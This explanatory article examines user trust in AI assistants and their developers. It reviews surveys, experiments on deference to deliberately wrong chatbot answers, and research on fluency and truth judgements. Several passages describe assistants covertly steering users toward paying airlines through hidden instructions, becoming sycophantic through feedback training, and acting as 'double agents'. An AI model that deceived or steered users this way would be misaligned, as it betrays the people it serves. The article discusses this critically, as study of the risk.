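# User trust in fluent AI assistants whose developers have different interests

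## What it means to trust an AI assistant and the company behind it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue it. The company that trains the model, called the developer, usually runs the assistant too. People also use these models through operators, which are businesses, such as banks or travel sites, that deploy a model in their own products and give it standing instructions. Anyone who takes an assistant's advice therefore depends on a company as well as a program, and the company has its own interests.

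Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which flight to take from Chicago to Lisbon in May, for under $700 and without a night in an airport. The assistant recommends one and gives reasons. If she books it, she is relying on the assistant's ability to read the timetable and fare correctly. She is also relying on its loyalty, meaning that it recommended the flight because it suits her and not because an airline pays the developer. Ability and loyalty can fail separately. An inept assistant may recommend a flight that does not exist, which she will discover by check-in at the latest. But if a disloyal assistant recommends a real flight at a real price that was only the second best on offer, she may never find out, because she never saw the better one.

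Some assistants can now make the purchase as well. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes how OpenAI's personal agents browse websites on their own computer and, for some subscribers in the United States, pay for what they find. The user confirms every payment, but a traveller who hands over the whole task may use her own judgement only at that step.

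### Reliance, trust and deference

Relying on something means acting on a prediction that it will work because it has worked before, without considering its motives. In the philosophical literature that *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) brings together, trust requires more than reliance. A person who trusts expects the other party to be able and willing to do the task, and also to mean well or honour a commitment. Trusting makes the person vulnerable, because the other party may let them down, and the more evidence they have, the less they need to trust.

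Deference is the behaviour of adopting an assistant's answer or advice in place of one's own judgement, with little or no checking. A traveller in a hurry may defer to an assistant she does not much trust, while one who trusts it may still check the fare out of habit.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, which comes very close to deference. *Caveat Usor*, a paper on vigilance towards AI, applies this idea to machines. On this account, people trust a system as a source on some subject when they have stopped questioning its output on that subject, and the system does not need a mind to be trusted in this way. The paper also recommends pairing trust with epistemic vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. This is sound advice for guarding against wrong departure times, but it helps less against a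 disloyal recommendation, because a system that favours a paying airline on its maker's instructions is working as designed and may show no such signs.

Many philosophers object that only persons can be trusted in the full sense. In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue this with the example of a navigation app that sends a driver new to a city along the fastest route, through a district notorious for car hijackings. An American couple sued Google after attackers injured and robbed them in a similar situation. But a navigation app is not presented as protection against hijackers. On Richard Holton's theory, trusting someone involves being ready to feel betrayed by them, and on Katherine Hawley's, it involves expecting them to keep a commitment. An app can neither betray anyone nor make a commitment, so Stamatiou and Karakonstantis conclude that people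 should say they rely on it rather than trust it.

Manzini and colleagues reply that people often experience their dealings with a machine as trust even when they know what it is, and that this exposes them to misuse whether or not "trust" is the correct word. They add that AI systems are too unpredictable for reliance in the strict sense, which presupposes regular behaviour. That reply is weak on its own, since dice are also unpredictable and nobody trusts or distrusts them. Their best reply is that trust in a machine can be trust in the people who made it. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis leave room for this, because they set aside trust in organisations on the ground that it always leads back to some human agent. So even if the strict view is right about the program, a developer can make promises and break them, and a traveller who learns of a secret commission can resent the developer.

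### Two targets and two grounds

The framework that Manzini and colleagues build on this has two targets of trust, the assistant and its developer, and two grounds for it. Competence trust is confidence that the assistant or developer is able to do the task well. Alignment trust is confidence that it acts on the user's interests and not on competing ones. For the flight to Lisbon the combinations come out like this:

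| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It finds real flights and compares fares correctly. | It ranks flights by what the traveller wants. |
| Developer | It can build and test a system that does this dependably. | It wants the ranking to serve the traveller and knows how to bring that about. |

A developer needs skill as well as goodwill to serve users' interests. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose developers tuned it on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss illness. Its advice is compelling but unsafe, although nobody meant to harm the patient. They also describe a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend that books her holidays, although it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. Better engineering would fix the medical assistant, but it would make the holiday assistant more effective at serving interests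 other than the user's.

On this account, trust is justified when it is reasonable given the user's evidence. But people form alignment trust on thin evidence. A friendly manner can produce it, and so can the assistant's role. Someone who asks for medical advice, for example, may expect the assistant to be committed to her health, as she would rightly expect of a doctor. Misplaced distrust also does harm, because a person who turns away a capable and loyal assistant goes without its help.

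### Where a company can shape an answer

Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text. The developer chooses the text, and a model trained on a lot of praise for one airline may repeat some of it, but this is an imprecise way to influence any particular answer.

Training on feedback is more precise. People, or other models standing in for them, score or compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones rated highly. Whoever writes the scoring rules decides what counts as a good answer, including how the assistant talks about its own developer. Feedback can also bias the model without anyone intending it. If raters prefer agreeable answers, for instance, the model becomes more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

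The developer or operator can also influence the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation and the user usually doesn't see. A travel site could add one sentence telling the model to put partner airlines first. That change would take effect immediately, whereas retraining the model would take time and money.

Finally, the interface around the model determines where the assistant looks for flights, the order in which the options appear, and which of them have a "book" button. This could matter most for the Lisbon trip, because even a model that compares fares honestly cannot recommend an airline that is missing from its data.

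Different companies may control different stages of building and deploying an assistant. Manzini and colleagues point out that a model's maker cannot foresee every product that others build on it. The business that deploys the model may have no access to its internal workings. The traveller deals with a single assistant and cannot tell whose instructions shaped a given sentence.

The user is at a disadvantage in other ways too. The developer knows what it trained the assistant to optimise and which tests it ran, while users see neither the training nor the "secret instructions", as the security technologist Bruce Schneier put it in *AI and Trust* (2023). Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as safety, and even developers only partly understand their large models. But the developer can also look across millions of conversations, which a single user can't do, however careful. Suppose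 an assistant faces many evenly balanced choices and should pick airline A half the time, but picks it 60% of the time because A pays the developer. It would take around a hundred comparable bookings to distinguish this bias from chance. Someone who flies twice a year would need fifty years to make that many, while the company could find the bias in its logs in an afternoon.

In a global study by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 66% of people used AI regularly and on purpose, but about half did not feel that they understood AI or when and how it is used. Knowing more may make people warier. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who said they understood how language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among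 the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The gap was larger between frequent users, who rated their trust at 3.43, and infrequent users, who rated it at 2.85. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether using ChatGPT increases trust or whether people who already trust it use it more.

### Why the interests diverge only in part

None of this makes the developer the user's opponent, because developers want to keep their users and would lose them if the assistant kept booking bad flights. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to satisfy users but add that other aims, such as profit, compete with it. Interests diverge when the developer or operator gains from an answer that is not the best one for the user. They hardly diverge on dates, prices and booking references, because a mistake there loses the company a customer.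 They diverge more in the choice between two acceptable flights, where the user would be content even with the worse one.

A rough calculation, with an invented figure for the airline's payment, suggests how far the need to keep users satisfied protects them. Suppose the airline would pay the developer $10 for a booking that is slightly worse for the traveller, who pays $20 a month for her subscription, or $240 a year. If she would cancel on finding out, steering her (shifting her choice towards what benefits the company or a sponsor) is profitable over the year only if the chance of discovery is below 10/240, or about 4%. She is certain to discover that a flight does not exist, but the chance that she notices she was steered to a less convenient departure time may be well under 4%. The calculation leaves out scandal, which could lose a developer many subscribers at once and is probably the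 stronger restraint. It also assumes that the user pays. According to Mediasat, OpenAI has more than 100 million paying customers among over 1.2 billion weekly users, so most users have no subscription to cancel.

Schneier is more pessimistic. He calls search engines and social media feeds "double agents" because they already serve the user while secretly serving their corporate owners, and he expects assistants to do the same while seeming friendlier. The precedent gives his argument force, but the comparison also implies that assistants would be useful to the people they deceive, since a double agent has to do a good deal of real work for its target to keep its post.

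### Trust in the product and trust in the maker

A very large and fast-growing number of people are in this position. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months, and that its volume of search-like questions had reached about a fifth of Google's. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 people for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. Looking for information is among the most common uses.

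The best-known figures comparing users' trust in AI assistants with their trust in the companies behind them come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. 55% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Chatbots ranked above elected representatives, civil servants and faith leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions.

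The 21-point gap is hard to interpret because the two questions differed. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people rated chatbots on whether they act "in their best interests", and companies on whether they "do what is right". Someone can consistently believe that ChatGPT serves her well and that OpenAI behaves badly towards artists or office workers. It is still striking that 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, because the chatbot question is about alignment, where the maker's interests matter.

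The polling firm Morning Consult allows a cleaner comparison in the United States because it asks whether each brand does the right thing, using the same words every time. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) shows that the share of Americans who trust ChatGPT exceeds the share who distrust it by 18 points, compared with 9 points for OpenAI. The gap between the two therefore remains when the wording is identical, though it is smaller. Some of it may reflect unfamiliarity, since 44% had no opinion of OpenAI and missing opinions pull the margin towards zero. The margin varies far more between countries than between ChatGPT and OpenAI. For ChatGPT, it is 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada.

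More Americans are using chatbots, even though confidence in AI companies remains low. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in August 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% to 49%, according to Laughlin's figures.

Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) reports that participants in the global surveys often said they trusted the chatbot because it has no agenda, no ambition and no obvious reason to mislead. That may be true of the program, but it leaves out the people who write its instructions. The Collective Intelligence Project's researchers compared the pattern to cars, which people also trust more than they trust carmakers. But they noted that an assistant, unlike a car, keeps changing, because its developer adjusts and retrains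 it in ways that users rarely see. A traveller who tested her assistant's flight advice in March and found it good may be taking advice in May from a system with the same name but new instructions.

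## How far people follow AI answers, right or wrong

Surveys record how much people say they trust an assistant. To test how people use its answers and whether they catch the wrong ones, researchers need to know in advance which are wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) deliberately made a chatbot give some wrong answers. They ran three preregistered experiments, with predictions and methods recorded beforehand, on a total of 1,372 people.

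Each participant worked through seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way. The researchers controlled the chatbot much as an operator does through a system prompt.

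### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The rest consulted a chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had one available solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong, a loss of about 14 points (15 in the paper's abstract).

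The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. Somebody who already believes that the ball costs 10 cents, and then reads the same from the chatbot, counts as following it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Accuracy fell by 14 points across all the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, but people consulted it on only 53% of them, which implies a drop of about 27 points on the puzzles where they asked. If they would otherwise have solved 46% of these too, consulting the chatbot more than halved the number they got right.

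Having the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

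In the second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit did not make them consult the chatbot more often, but it made the chatbot's accuracy matter a great deal. Among people who used it at least twice, those in a hurry solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Without its help, people in a hurry solved 33%, and even people with unlimited time solved only 47%.

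The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, at 92% against 88%, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, far below the 64% they solved without it. Because payment and feedback came together, it is unclear which of them helped.

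As Shaw and Nave note, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which they called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people frequently prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. The group with feedback could have developed an aversion, since the chatbot repeatedly misled them, but they kept following its good answers.

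The paper also reports that people accepted wrong answers 73% of the time. The 80% figure comes from the first experiment alone, which had no time limit, payment or feedback. The 73% figure pools all three experiments, including the group with payment and feedback, which accepted wrong answers 58% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases, people rejected the wrong answer, but in about a quarter of those cases they then gave a different wrong answer. Both figures leave out the puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot. If those puzzles are included, people in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready.

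Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool for a limited task, such as a calculator for a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. The name goes somewhat beyond the data, because the experiments recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer.

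### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The puzzles always required an answer, but in ordinary life people can also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how AI advice affects that choice in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants leave any question unanswered. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got the questions wrong.

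In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it only 3% of the time. Across the unpaid groups of three experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. In a separate experiment, the only one that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the accuracy and confidence figures side by side, although they come from different experiments. In the confidence experiment, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. The researchers suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess, but the share of "I don't know" answers fell by a large amount in every experiment.

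In three of the experiments some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. One of these, with 843 people, reminded them of the terms at every question. Its results, with the share of wrong answers found by subtraction, were:

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
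| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payment, wrong answers more than doubled when AI was available. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. But right answers also fell by 17 points, so some people gave up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Payment made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers and admitted ignorance slightly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would restore fewer "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but it raised their share by a similar amount with and without AI. People still deferred to the AI enough to lose money. At the rates in the table, the average person with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average person without it,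 although nobody had to use the AI. But the sums were tiny, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do when they put an AI summary above their results. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with it, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

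The confidence ratings suggest that people generally believed the AI answers they repeated. Someone with an answer on the screen has less reason to write "I don't know", and may pass the answer on without believing it. But people who did this would have reported low confidence, and the average was 76 without payment and 74 with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their results with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although averaging the two opinions would have served them better. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people have a firm opinion on film questions like the one about the pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. Knowing little about the films may also explain why people consulted the AI on most of the film questions but on only about half of the puzzles, which they could try to solve themselves.

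### Reading results from planted errors

In both sets of experiments, the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong, which was about half the time on the puzzles and nearly always on the films. Ordinary assistants are wrong much less often. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these newer models were often right, and the only question all three got wrong was the hardest, about a character's car. The experiments therefore measure how often people miss an AI's errors, but not how much harm assistants do in normal use, which also depends on how often the assistants err.

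People did better overall even with the unreliable chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment than without one. They solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, an average of 51%, compared with 46% for people without a chatbot. If people had followed it at the same rates however often it was right, it would have needed to be right on only about 36% of the puzzles for them to do as well as people without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because a person may do well to defer to a system that is usually better. But this calculation assumes that errors are accidental, and an adviser with a different interest could make errors that serve that interest.

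Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model that was nearly always wrong so that nobody could explain the deference as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That argument works only in hindsight, because the participants did not know the model's record on these questions. Many will have used assistants that are usually right, and they may have deferred out of a habit that works well elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually correct.

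Even allowing for these objections, whether people accepted an answer depended little on whether it was right. In the first puzzle experiment, they accepted 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones, although they could have solved most of the puzzles with a minute of arithmetic. A traveller comparing two acceptable flights has no similar way to check the assistant's answer, so there is little reason to expect her to do better.

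### Who defers most and least

Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of deference that Shaw and Nave found. Across all three experiments, among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with more than four times the odds of accepting its answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were less likely to accept wrong answers, as were people who scored higher on a short intelligence test.

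In the experiment with the time limit, neither intelligence nor need for cognition predicted whether people followed the chatbot. Intelligence also did not differ between participants who used the chatbot regularly and the roughly one-third who used it once or never. Trust predicted deference in the first and second experiments, but the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have shaped it.

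*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports similar results for a more everyday task. In the study, 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. They could request a plan that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, and an on-screen notice warned that such systems make mistakes. They requested one for 81% of the events. Participants asked more often and copied more if they were confident in the AI, and did both less if they were confident in their own planning. Age and education made no significant difference and gender made only a small one, though a sample of 200 could miss weak effects.

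The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each AI plan. People who requested advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who did not. Yet the plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those written without it. The advice was therefore useful, but people seldom noticed what it left out. People chose whether to request advice, so both differences may partly reflect who chose to ask.

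A second experiment, with 300 people, removed that problem by giving advice at random. Receiving advice raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves. The survey of Edinburgh students had left open whether using an assistant increases trust or people who already trust it use it more. Colombatto and colleagues found evidence for both within a single short task, which suggests that deferring to an AI can lead people to defer to it more. The task was too short to show whether the effect lasts for months.

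### Deference in real conversations

People also act on AI advice about their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people for the UK AI Security Institute. Of those who discussed a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, so people were apparently more careful when more depended on the advice. The figures are self-reported, and some people may have thought the advice over first or intended to do the same thing anyway, which would not count as deference.

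In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more extreme deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used another AI model to flag conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But when moderate cases were included, the rate reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in those about software development.

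In the flagged conversations, many users asked for exact wording to send to a partner or relative, accepted it with a word such as "perfect" and returned for the next message. They seldom pushed back, which is partly because handing over decisions was one of the reasons for flagging a conversation. Some users later regretted messages they had sent and told the assistant that the words had not felt like their own. The researchers could detect this regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound.

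These low rates are compatible with the high laboratory rates because they measure something much narrower. A user who copies a slightly wrong fare into a travel budget has deferred to the AI, but this would hardly count in the study. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference is not harmful in itself, and that it matters whether it leads people to false beliefs or to choices that do not fit their values.

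The study also used ratings to test whether users object to such conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often including expressions of regret, but remained above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users' approval may therefore reveal little about errors they have not noticed.

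There is also field evidence from schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built, and interprets this as cognitive surrender across a whole population. The loss of learning is consistent with that interpretation, but students can copy an answer to finish their homework without having an opinion on whether it is right. The finding is therefore better evidence of lost practice than of misplaced trust.

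Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. All of them had several exchanges, so the sample leaves out everyone who took the first answer and left. In 86% of the conversations, the user built on or refined earlier replies, but people can refine an answer without checking it. When Claude produced a document, a piece of code or some other finished item, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question the reasoning (by 3.1) or point out missing context (by 5.2). Anthropic suggests that people may assume work that looks finished is finished, or may test it elsewhere, for example by running the code.

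## Why fluent and confident wording is taken for competence

Research in psychology has found that people more readily believe what they find easy to read, which fits Anthropic's more recent suggestion that people assume work is finished when it looks finished. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy a statement feels to take in. An assistant's clean grammar, familiar phrases and tidy layout make its answers easy to take in, whether or not they are right.

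### From easy reading to a judgement of truth

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz, in *On judgments of truth & beauty*, explains how people come to believe a statement because it is easy to take in. A reader may find a statement easy to take in only because the print is clear. Familiar things are also easy to take in, so the statement feels familiar and she concludes that she has heard it before. If she has, other people probably believe it, and what many people believe is often true. Each inference is reasonable, but she has mistaken the effect of clear print for a memory. People also take difficulty as a sign that something is new. In one experiment, they judged a product more innovative when its description was in a font that was hard to read.

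Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading alone could change what people believe. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Since the colour of a statement has no bearing on whether it is true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading had affected the students' judgements.

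Repetition has a stronger effect than clear print. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found in 1977 that people rate a statement as truer when they hear it a second time. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) give the example of a claim that in Malaya the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him. Hearing this twice provides no new evidence, but it makes the claim easier to process. Across 70 studies, repetition raised judgements of truth by about half a standard deviation, compared with about an eighth for colour in the city experiment. Clear print can therefore sway a guess, but these results give no reason to think that it overcomes good grounds for doubt.

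People appear to learn from experience to treat ease as a sign of truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that they do this because the two have usually gone together, and he reversed the effect by first giving people practice in which ease usually went with falsehood. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* also supports a learned link. Repetition can make information seem more fake as well as more true, which would be odd if ease simply made people more approving.

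It is often reasonable to treat a statement that is easy to understand as more likely to be true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when people are justified in doing this. They concluded that ease is a useful guide if people meet more true statements than false ones, and that it becomes more useful as the share of true statements grows.

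### When good prose was expensive

Readers also judge a writer by the quality of the text. Writing a clear, well-organised page about tax law used to require some knowledge of tax law, or at least time and a good editor. Economists call such a page a costly signal, following work by Michael Spence in 1973. A costly signal is informative because it is harder to produce for people who lack the quality it indicates.

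Suppose that half of all writers on a subject are competent, and that 90% of the competent writers and 20% of the incompetent ones write fluently. Out of 100 writers, 45 are then competent and fluent, and 10 are incompetent and fluent. The chance that a fluent text comes from a competent writer is

45 / (45 + 10) ≈ 82%.

Reading a fluent text has raised the reader's estimate that its writer is competent from 50% to 82%. Now suppose that a language model lets everyone write fluently. All 100 texts are fluent and 50 still come from competent writers, so the correct estimate falls back to 50%, but a reader who keeps the old habit is still 82% confident. Even if only 60% of incompetent writers can produce fluent text, the correct estimate falls to 60%.

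Tailored job proposals also came to count for less after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the particular job. Before ChatGPT's release, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth a cut of only $14.85.

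Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to value a good proposal. Applicants who spent longer on a job post wrote better proposals and were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half, but even this small effort helped to distinguish good workers from bad ones. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and those that applicants spent more time on scored lower. Across all applications in the later period, a high score no longer predicted a five-star job.

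Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters on the same platform, also found that the letters had become less informative, but found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. These results are largely compatible, because removing the signal in the simulation mostly changed who got the jobs and reduced the number of hires by only 1.5%.

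The study supports the argument about costly signals better than the one about polish. Even before ChatGPT, employers placed no detectable value on a proposal's general qualities, such as clear English and a professional tone. They valued signs that the applicant had read the post and thought about it. But an assistant supplies these signs too. When the traveller asks about Lisbon, the reply addresses her $700 limit and her wish not to spend a night in an airport. Such a reply from a human adviser would have shown that the adviser had given her trip some attention.

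Employers began to give less weight to better proposals soon after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because they had heard of it or had seen jobs go wrong. Although better proposals no longer predicted success, employers still gave them some weight, but much less than before.

### How well people judge fluent answers

Readers of AI text seem to have adjusted less. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were fabricated, with details such as a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty", but matched the true ones in length and tone. Given no other information, people rated the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts sounded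 "believable and well written".

A panel beside the text restored participants' judgement by showing how many of the text's claims had been verified and which sources supported them. With the panel, true summaries scored 8.08 and fabrications 3.93. With a plain "Made with AI" banner, the scores were much closer, at 6.70 and 5.04. But the panel was always correct, because the researchers set it by hand. When they tested an automatic version of the measure on 200 AI answers, it distinguished true answers from false ones barely better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that people will use good evidence about a text if they get it, but this design still lacks a reliable way to produce that evidence automatically.

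All the summaries were fluent, so the experiment cannot measure how much fluency raised the ratings. It does show that laypeople have little basis for telling true texts from false ones when both read equally well, as in the 50% case above. The topics also differed between conditions. Without the panel or banner, every true summary was about quantum computing, while the fabrications were about silk or matcha. If laypeople find quantum computing less believable, the difference in topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

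A model's internal confidence is often a better guide to its errors than its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared two measures of confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. One was the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. The other was how likely the study's 301 participants thought the answer was to be correct after reading the model's explanation.

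People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to a more accurate assistant would naturally guess too high.

That objection applies less easily to their other result, on telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but people's confidence was higher only 59% to 60% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better.

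In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People who treat a detailed answer as a well-founded one can therefore be misled, since a model can easily add another hundred words.

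People trusted an answer most when the model sounded sure, less when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began with "I am not sure". Among the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though in everyday use they could have looked it up.

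Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a model might sound more certain than its internal confidence warrants. First, people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on their ratings may produce explanations that are too convincing. Second, a model that has already stated an answer may continue with text that fits it. The models in the study are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but users still depend on the developer to make the wording match the model's confidence.

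People do not always prefer the smoother text. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 people to judge translations with the original text on the screen. Some translations were easy to read, and others kept more of the original's content. For simple stories, people preferred the more faithful version. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, they showed no reliable preference. People can evidently judge a translation by more than how easily it reads when the content is simple enough to compare, but having the source in view did not help them when the source was hard to understand.

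### Clarity as a reason to stop looking

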